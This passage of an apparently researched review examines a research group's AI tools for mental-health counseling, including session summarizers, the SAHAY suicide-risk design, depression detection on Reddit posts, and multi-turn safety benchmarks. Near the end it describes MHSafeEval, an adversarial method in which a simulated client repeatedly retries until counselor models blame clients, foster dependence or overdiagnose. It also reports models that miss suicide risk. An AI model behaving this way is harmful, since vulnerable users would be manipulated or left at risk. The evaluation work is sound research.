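On each criterion, 0 meant unacceptable, 1 meant acceptable with modification and 2 meant acceptable for commercial use. ConSum averaged 0.94. Srivastava and colleagues conclude that the summaries are acceptable in therapy settings, because this score falls within a standard range of 0.70 to 1.40, but by the scale's own definitions it is slightly below "acceptable with modification". The experts also found that ConSum had trouble with metaphors and small transcript errors.

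The review was small. The detailed scores come from two raters, not three. Every score is a multiple of one-eighth, so each rater may have scored as few as eight summaries.

It was not independent either, because the psychologist, Grin Lord, was a co-author of the paper, and mpathic.ai's experts had also reviewed MEMO's labels. The company recommended using ConSum with its customers and had signed an agreement with the researchers to train the system on a larger set of conversations. Srivastava and colleagues considered it unethical to build a commercial product on HOPE's public videos, and their experts wanted more varied training data first. In 2022 the researchers still said they hoped to deploy ConSum soon.

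### Testing eleven language models

Two years later, the group tested whether LLMs could summarize counseling sessions. In *Exploring the Efficacy of Large Language Models in Summarizing Mental Health Counseling*, Adhikary, Srivastava and colleagues (2024) asked the models for three summaries of each session, one per counseling component, so that a therapist could look up a patient's history without reading the rest. Their dataset, MentalCLOUDS, adds a reference summary for each component to 191 of the MEMO sessions, with 131 used for training, 21 for validation and 39 for testing.

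The eleven models include two that other researchers had adapted to mental health, MentalLlama and MentalBART. The table gives ROUGE-1 F1 scores for each component.

| Model | Symptom and history | Patient discovery | Reflecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| MentalLlama | 30.86 | 30.95 | 39.52 |
| MentalBART | 28.00 | 29.94 | 34.46 |
| Mistral | 25.41 | 27.54 | 38.33 |
| Flan-T5 | 24.80 | 24.44 | 30.15 |
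| Llama 2 | 23.47 | 26.10 | 31.22 |
| T5 | 19.74 | 15.34 | 24.31 |
| GPT-J | 17.88 | 28.85 | 23.71 |
| BART | 16.26 | 26.72 | 18.08 |
| Phi-2 | 13.81 | 12.45 | 6.91 |
| GPT-Neo | 13.01 | 17.83 | 1.74 |
| GPT-2 | 8.91 | 19.57 | 4.08 |

MentalLlama came first on all three components. Adhikary and colleagues also report ROUGE-2, ROUGE-L and BERTScore, but some of those figures can't be right. An average F1 can't be higher than the midpoint of average precision and average recall. For symptom and history, MentalLlama has a ROUGE-L precision of 27.73 and a recall of 27.30, but an F1 of 29.55. Mistral and Llama 2 have the same problem. The ROUGE-1 scores don't break this rule, so they are safer to use.

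Five clinicians, each with more than ten years of experience, then rated the three best models on the same six criteria as in the ConSum review.

| Criterion (0 to 2) | Mistral | MentalLlama | MentalBART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affective attitude | 1.12 | 1.12 | 0.95 |
| Burden | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.28 |
| Ethicality | 1.42 | 1.36 | 1.33 |
| Coherence | 1.13 | 1.06 | 1.01 |
| Opportunity cost | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.84 |
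| Perceived effectiveness | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.76 |

The clinicians rated Mistral, which has no special training in mental health, at least as highly as MentalLlama on every criterion. The differences are tiny, so the two are best treated as equal. On average, the clinicians found no invented or nonsensical content in about three-quarters of the 39 test summaries. They found too much such content in 11% of Mistral's summaries, 8% of MentalLlama's and 5% of MentalBART's.

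Adhikary and colleagues conclude that the models are "not suitable for clinical use as they stand now". They base this on the models' low scores for opportunity cost and effectiveness, and on specific failures. The models often mixed the patient's history with the therapist's interpretation, which can cause legal problems because a court may accept the history as evidence but not the interpretation. The models also didn't identify the type of therapy or record its techniques. They left out important negative findings about suicide risk and substance use, so the next therapist can't tell, for example, whether a patient denied having suicidal thoughts or was never asked. In at least one case, a model missed a suicide risk.

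This verdict is much harsher than the one on ConSum, although the scores are higher. Mistral averaged 1.15 over the six criteria, MentalLlama 1.12 and MentalBART 1.03, compared with 0.94 for ConSum. Different people gave the ratings, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but the main difference is in how the researchers interpreted them. The 2024 verdict is more convincing because it is based on errors that would matter to a clinician, and an acceptable average can hide a missed suicide risk.

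The newest models in the benchmark date from late 2023, and Adhikary and colleagues left out closed models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, as well as any model larger than 7 billion parameters. A 2025 study by Sahu and colleagues, which the review *Large Language Models in Mental Health* (2026) discusses alongside the benchmark, tested even older models, including versions of BART, T5 and Pegasus. The benchmark's scores are weak evidence about current LLMs, but its list of failures is still a useful guide to what a new test should check.

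### Planning a summary and rating trust

In *Knowledge Planning in Large Language Models for Domain-Aligned Counseling Summarization* (2024), Srivastava, Joshi and colleagues tried to improve LLM summaries with PIECE, which guides the model as it writes with a "plan" made of vectors rather than words. One part of the plan represents the clinically relevant utterances, which PIECE selects by removing filler and applying a PHQ-9 filter like ConSum's. The other represents the conversation's order and connections as a graph. Adding the plan to MentalLlama raised ROUGE-1 on MEMO from 47.92 to 49.62, compared with 45.36 for ConSum. A clinical psychologist preferred PIECE's summaries to MentalLlama's in 56.3% of cases and marked about 12% as containing hallucinations. In one short session, a patient worried about children who were using drugs. PIECE left the children out and wrote at length about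 the patient's self-doubt and guilt. The researchers attribute such errors to a tendency to add exaggerated detail to short sessions, but the PHQ-9 filter might also have caused this one, since it favors signs of depression.

A summary records what happened in a session, while the group's trust ratings are meant to show how well it is going. In *Trust Modeling in Counseling Conversations*, Srivastava, Shaik and colleagues (2025) had to revise their rating guidelines twice to raise agreement between annotators from 0.22 to 0.77. The best model, Mental-BART, matched the annotators' rating 89% of the time, compared with about 23% for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5. The comparison is unfair to the larger models because Mental-BART was trained on the ratings, while GPT-4o and Gemini were given no examples and were unlikely to guess conventions such as starting every session at 2.5. Llama 3.1's 67% is better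 evidence for the small models' advantage. Even the 89% is less impressive than it looks, because trust changes at only about one in ten patient utterances. A rule that repeated the annotators' previous rating would also be right about 90% of the time, but it would miss every change. Therapists would mainly want to know about the changes, especially since trust typically rose by half a level at a time but fell by a full level.

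## Diagnosis, suicide prevention and the laboratory's safety concerns

The systems described so far all begin with a counseling session, so the patient has already found help. Chakraborty has also worked on reaching people who haven't, particularly people at risk of suicide in India. Software used to identify people who need help can do more damage than software used to write notes, because someone it misses might not be checked on by anyone else.

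### Chakraborty's position on safe use

Chakraborty's clearest statements about safety are in co-authored papers. The group's first counseling paper makes no diagnostic claims for SPARTA. *SAHAY* (Singh, Sethi and colleagues, 2025), the group's proposal for a suicide-prevention system, limits AI to a supporting role, "with all therapeutic decisions residing with mental health professionals". In *coTherapist*, Adhikary, Rawat and Chakraborty (2026) say they designed their model "strictly as a clinician's assistant, not a replacement".

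The lecture summary that Chakraborty published under his name alone is more ambitious. He hopes for a virtual assistant that gives users "an end-to-end counseling experience", and he wants summaries partly so that the software can handle returning clients. He mentions the chatbots Woebot and Wysa as tools already known for helping people. He doesn't mention suicide risk, harmful replies or supervision by a clinician. A summary of a 45-minute talk leaves out a lot, and this one is undated, so readers can't tell from it whether he has become more cautious.

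In February 2025, Chakraborty and seven co-authors published a comment in *Nature Machine Intelligence* called *The promise of generative AI for suicide prevention in India*. Singh and colleagues cite it to support their view that generative AI is promising for this purpose. They add that existing systems don't suit India, because they use too few kinds of data, aren't adapted to its regions and don't work closely enough with human experts.

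### How SAHAY would work

Chakraborty and Salam Michael Singh, also of IIT Delhi, designed SAHAY (a Hindi word for help) with two psychiatrists from the National Institute of Mental Health and Neuro Sciences (NIMHANS), the lead center for India's free public mental-health helpline, TeleMANAS. The helpline would provide the human side of SAHAY. It has taken more than 3.4 million calls since 2022, according to South First's *Youngsters turn to AI for mental health* (2026), and some callers have already talked to a chatbot.

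The case for such a system starts with a shortage of psychiatrists. India has about 0.75 per 100,000 people, a quarter of the recommended number, and recorded 164,033 suicides in 2021. Singh and colleagues argue that clinics see only the people who come forward, and see them only occasionally. They also say that over 60% of people who die by suicide had no previous contact with mental-health services. But the study they cite for this covers previous diagnoses among young people in the United States, so the figure for India may be quite different.

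SAHAY would combine four kinds of data:

- social-media posts, from people who have opted in;
- readings from phones and wearable devices, such as sleep, activity and heart rate;
- short questionnaires on the person's phone, including the PHQ-9, the GAD-7 and the Columbia scale, which asks about suicidal thoughts and behavior;
- health records.

Suppose a student who has signed up starts posting that she is a burden to her family. An LLM would flag the posts as a possible sign of distress, and SAHAY would send her a few questions about how she feels now. It would compare her answers with the readings from her watch, which might show that she has hardly slept. The LLM would then rate her risk as low, medium or high.

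If her risk was low, she would get support from AI. If it was medium, SAHAY would pass her to a TeleMANAS counselor, and if it was high, to a mental-health professional such as a psychiatrist. The counselor would receive the risk rating, the evidence behind it and the order in which the warning signs appeared. Clinicians could send critical cases to a hospital. Afterward, SAHAY would schedule follow-up calls and keep monitoring her until the clinical team decided she no longer needed it. Singh and colleagues also want to map areas with many suicides, so that outreach teams can go to places with few psychiatrists.

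The proposal is inconsistent about who handles high-risk cases first, which could matter in an emergency. In the overview, these cases go to mental-health professionals, but in the detailed description they first go to a counselor, who decides whether to involve a specialist.

SAHAY would also pass a case to a human expert whenever the model was too uncertain. This is a sensible safeguard, but Singh and colleagues don't explain how they would measure uncertainty or where they would set the limit. The safeguard also wouldn't catch confident errors, so if the LLM wrongly but confidently rated the student as low risk, she would get only AI support. Although professionals would make the therapeutic decisions, the model would largely determine who reached them.

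### Privacy, languages and plans for evaluation

Singh and colleagues promise consent, encryption and compliance with Indian and European data-protection law. They also plan to use differential privacy, which adds random noise to statistics to hide whether a particular person is in the data. That would suit the map of high-risk areas, but it can't protect the student in the same way once SAHAY raises an alarm, because the counselor has to know whom to call. The student's privacy would then depend on consent and on who has access to her file. Singh and colleagues acknowledge further problems, including that users may not be able to override the AI's decisions and outside auditors may not be able to see how it makes them.

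Most existing models work best in English, but TeleMANAS operates in more than 20 Indian languages. SAHAY would use conversations about mental health to adapt multilingual models such as BLOOM and Aya, along with models built for Hindi. Translation alone would not be enough because, as Singh and colleagues note, people in many Indian communities report physical symptoms more often than emotional distress, and may refer only indirectly to family conflict or pressure at school.

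One of the planned datasets also looks like a mistake. Singh and colleagues describe SHARP as a dataset that tracks patients' suicide risk over time, but their link leads to a Utah state survey of the same name, which asks school students about their health and behavior.

SAHAY is a design, and Singh and colleagues report no results. They plan to measure how accurately it detects risk, how well it works across languages, how quickly counselors respond and whether PHQ-9 and GAD-7 scores improve. They set no targets for these, and they don't plan to measure suicides or suicide attempts, which the system is meant to prevent.

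### Why most alarms would be false

Suicide is rare enough that even an accurate detector would mostly flag people who are not going to die by suicide. Singh and colleagues give India's rate as 16.5 per 100,000 people a year, from 2016. Suppose a detector has 90% sensitivity, meaning that it flags 90% of the people who will die by suicide, and 90% specificity, meaning that it correctly passes over 90% of everyone else. Among 100,000 people it would raise:

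true alarms = 0.90 × 16.5 ≈ 15

false alarms = 0.10 × (100,000 − 16.5) ≈ 9,998

Only about one in 670 of the detector's alarms would be correct. If 14 million people signed up, roughly 1% of India's population, it would raise about 1.4 million false alarms a year, more than the roughly one million calls a year that TeleMANAS has averaged.

Real detectors miss far more people than this imaginary one. Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, combined 53 studies covering 35 million records. In the studies that followed groups of people over time, the algorithms had 45% sensitivity and 95% specificity for suicide. The table applies those figures to 100,000 people from the general population and to 100,000 patients leaving hospital after treatment for self-harm, about 2% of whom die by suicide within a year.

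| Group and detector | Suicides | True alarms | False alarms | Missed | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General population, 90% and 90% | 16.5 | 15 | 9,998 | 2 | 0.15% |
| General population, 45% and 95% | 16.5 | 7 | 4,999 | 9 | 0.15% |
| After self-harm, 45% and 95% | 2,000 | 900 | 4,900 | 1,100 | 16% |

When the detector is used only on a high-risk group, its alarms are about a hundred times more likely to be right, but it still misses more than half of the deaths. Spittal and colleagues conclude that the algorithms are no better than older risk questionnaires and not accurate enough for screening or for deciding who gets treatment. For people who come to hospital after self-harm, they recommend assessing every patient's needs and offering them all effective aftercare, without first sorting them by risk.

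The findings of Spittal and colleagues are strong evidence against using SAHAY to predict suicide, though they didn't test SAHAY itself. None of the 53 studies took place in India, and most of the algorithms used health records, insurance claims or registries, whereas SAHAY would also use posts, questionnaires and wearable data. Spittal and colleagues judged only three of the studies to be at low risk of bias, so there is little reason to think the algorithms' true accuracy is higher than reported.

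Singh and colleagues recognize that false alarms could overwhelm crisis teams and that missed cases could leave people without help. They propose a graded response in which people make the later decisions. This makes a false alarm less harmful, since a call from a counselor is far milder than a hospital admission. Many "false" alarms would also reach people who are in real distress or might attempt suicide and survive, and some of them would welcome the call. Spittal and colleagues discuss a simulation in which follow-up contact could be cost-effective even with a sensitivity of 17%, provided that specificity was 95%.

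But a graded response helps only the people whom the model flags. It also needs counselors, and the shortage of trained people is the reason for building SAHAY. A more defensible version would have a person briefly assess everyone who asked for help, and use the model to help prepare for the assessment. Spittal and colleagues suggest a related use of AI, looking for problems in a patient's life that treatment could change, such as drinking or a failing relationship.

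### Labeling a post and diagnosing a person

SAHAY would depend partly on how well LLMs can recognize distress in online posts. Hengle, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Still Not Quite There!* with ANGST, a set of 2,876 Reddit posts that psychologists labeled as showing depression, anxiety, both or neither. Chakraborty is not an author, and no author lists LCS2 as an affiliation in the paper. However, on their websites, Hengle describes himself as an LCS2 researcher advised by Chakraborty, and Kulkarni lists an earlier research position with him there.

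ANGST is harder than many earlier datasets, which compared posts about depression with posts on unrelated subjects. All of ANGST's posts come from people who had said online that they had depression, anxiety or a related disorder, and the researchers chose them from those with the strongest emotional language. A model therefore can't succeed just by detecting that a post is about mental health.

The table gives macro-F1 scores. Hengle and colleagues trained the five small "Mental" models on another 7,667 posts that GPT-3.5 had labeled. The scores for the four LLMs are for prompts without examples.

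| Model | Depression or not | Anxiety or not | Both labels at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental-BERT (base) | 62.8 | 72.2 | – |
| Mental-BERT (large) | 63.1 | 69.2 | 65.2 |
| Mental-RoBERTa | 63.6 | 69.3 | 64.6 |
| Mental-XLNet | 65.0 | 70.0 | 64.8 |
| Mental-LongFormer | 63.3 | 70.8 | 64.8 |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 39.9 | 21.2 | 58.0 |
| Llama 2 (13B) | 54.9 | 39.8 | 58.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 56.5 | 41.0 | 60.5 |
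| GPT-4 | 67.4 | 74.0 | 66.7 |

GPT-4 did best in this comparison, although GPT-3.5 reached 67.4 on both labels at once when the prompt included examples. The small models came close to GPT-4 and easily beat Llama 2.

The main problem was again false alarms. GPT-4 found 94% of the posts that showed depression, but it also labeled 57% of the other posts as depressed. According to the psychologists, about half of the posts it labeled as anxious did not show anxiety. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also had trouble distinguishing past from present depression, so they could flag a person who writes about having recovered as someone who needs help.

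Current models would probably do better than GPT-4, which dates from 2023, but it is hard to say how much better because the psychologists often disagreed with each other. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.62 for depression and only 0.44 for anxiety.

Even a perfect score on ANGST would not amount to a diagnosis. The psychologists saw a single post, with no information about its author. A clinician who diagnoses depression asks how long the symptoms have lasted, how far they disrupt the person's life and whether something else, such as a physical illness or a drug, could explain them. A post includes that information only if its author happens to mention it. Hengle and colleagues suggest that models could serve as a first step for people who can't get mental-health care, but say that professionals must review the predictions before anyone confirms a diagnosis.

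### A model for therapists and a chatbot for the public

coTherapist fits the group's stated aim of assisting professionals better than SAHAY does. A therapist asks it a question, for example about a treatment technique, and it answers with references to textbooks and clinical guidelines. It is a version of Llama 3.2 with just 1 billion parameters, small enough to run on a phone or a clinic's own computer, so a therapist wouldn't have to send sensitive questions to an outside company.

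Adhikary and colleagues trained the model on psychotherapy texts, then on therapists' turns from MentalCLOUDS, the group's 2024 summary dataset, to give it a therapist's manner. To answer a question, coTherapist plans a reply, looks up relevant passages and writes a draft. It then checks the draft for errors and signs of a crisis, and revises it if necessary.

In a blind comparison, five clinical psychologists and fifteen psychology students rated coTherapist's answers against those of a version without the planning and checking steps. coTherapist scored 3.8 out of 5 for safety and trustworthiness, against 2.6 for the other version, and 4.2 for accuracy, against 2.1. These are large improvements over a weak baseline. Adhikary and colleagues deliberately left out large models, so the results don't show whether coTherapist would help a therapist more than a current LLM would. The researchers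 recommend using coTherapist only for low-risk supervision and for recalling treatment protocols, and not with clients. Given this evidence, that limit is reasonable.

The group has also built MenstLLaMA, a model that answers the public's questions about menstruation. Adhikary, Motiyani and colleagues (2025), including Chakraborty, present it in *Menstrual Health Education Using a Specialized Large Language Model in India*. The researchers were concerned that general-purpose LLMs can invent convincing medical facts and give answers that ignore Indian customs and taboos. They trained a version of Llama 3 on 23,820 questions and answers, many of which GPT-4 and Gemini had written from medical documents and experts had then checked.

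MenstLLaMA's answers were slightly closer to the reference answers than those of nine general-purpose models, including GPT-4o, with a BERTScore of 0.911 against GPT-4o's 0.896. Human ratings are more informative. Medical practitioners who tried the chatbot gave it 3.5 out of 5 for correctness, while 200 volunteers gave it 4.1. The two groups had different conversations, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but people who ask a chatbot for medical information often have trouble noticing its mistakes. The practitioners' score doesn't support the researchers' conclusion that the model has "exceptional accuracy".

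### Tests of harm over a whole conversation

Many of the laboratory's evaluations rate a single reply or summary, but harm in counseling can build up over several replies, for instance when a chatbot keeps reassuring someone whose situation is getting worse. Two independent studies from 2026 tested LLMs on whole conversations.

In *K-Bench*, Vowels, Vowels and colleagues (2026) had an LLM play 200 patients in conversations of up to 20 turns. Some patients were at risk from suicide, self-harm, domestic violence or substance misuse, and the risk could emerge gradually. The researchers tested 125 configurations of 33 models, and GPT-4o scored the conversations. Six clinicians rated 151 transcripts to check the scoring, and GPT-4o matched their consensus on 94% of items.

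The models did very well at supportive conversation and at basic clinical judgment, where the average score was 99.8 out of 100. They were weaker at risk exploration, which means asking the questions needed to understand the danger. Scores there averaged 79.9 and ranged from 22.1 to 93.1. READER had failed in the same way when it told a client "You're fine" and never asked about suicide. The best current models do far better than READER, and Claude Fable 5 had the highest score for handling risk overall, at 96.1.

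Vowels and colleagues checked that K-Bench's simulated patients resembled real ones, but the real conversations they used for comparison included nobody at risk. The check therefore doesn't show that the simulated patients talk about suicide the way real patients do.

SAHAY's response would depend on a rating of the severity of suicide risk. Two clinicians who read the same transcript gave the same severity rating only 66% of the time.

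In *MHSafeEval*, Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues (2026) looked for the worst behavior they could provoke in AI counselors. They defined seven kinds of harm, including blaming clients, making them dependent and treating normal feelings as illness, and four roles the counselor can play in it. A perpetrator starts the harm and causes it directly, while an instigator starts it indirectly. A facilitator takes an active part in harm that the client started, and an enabler lets it continue.

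An LLM played the client for up to ten turns. If the counselor model did nothing harmful, the LLM changed its approach and tried again, up to five times. This produced a harmful conversation in at least 91% of cases for each of the eight models tested, and in 99.7% for Gemma 4. Models failed most often by encouraging dependence, overdiagnosing or making clients doubt their own experience. Insults and false statements were harder to provoke, so a filter for toxic language would miss much of the harm.

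These results don't contradict K-Bench's high scores, because the two studies measure different things. K-Bench estimates how a model behaves with a fixed set of patients, while Lee and colleagues test whether a persistent search can find a failure. They also counted anything at or above the second of five severity levels as a failure, and their eight models included old or small ones such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1. Their 91% therefore doesn't measure how often ordinary conversations would go wrong.

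Both kinds of test would be useful for SAHAY's low-risk tier, where people would talk to AI without a counselor. The model would have to detect when someone's risk had been rated too low, which requires exploring risk, the most uneven skill in K-Bench. It would have to do this in Indian languages and with people who may describe despair as a headache or trouble at home.
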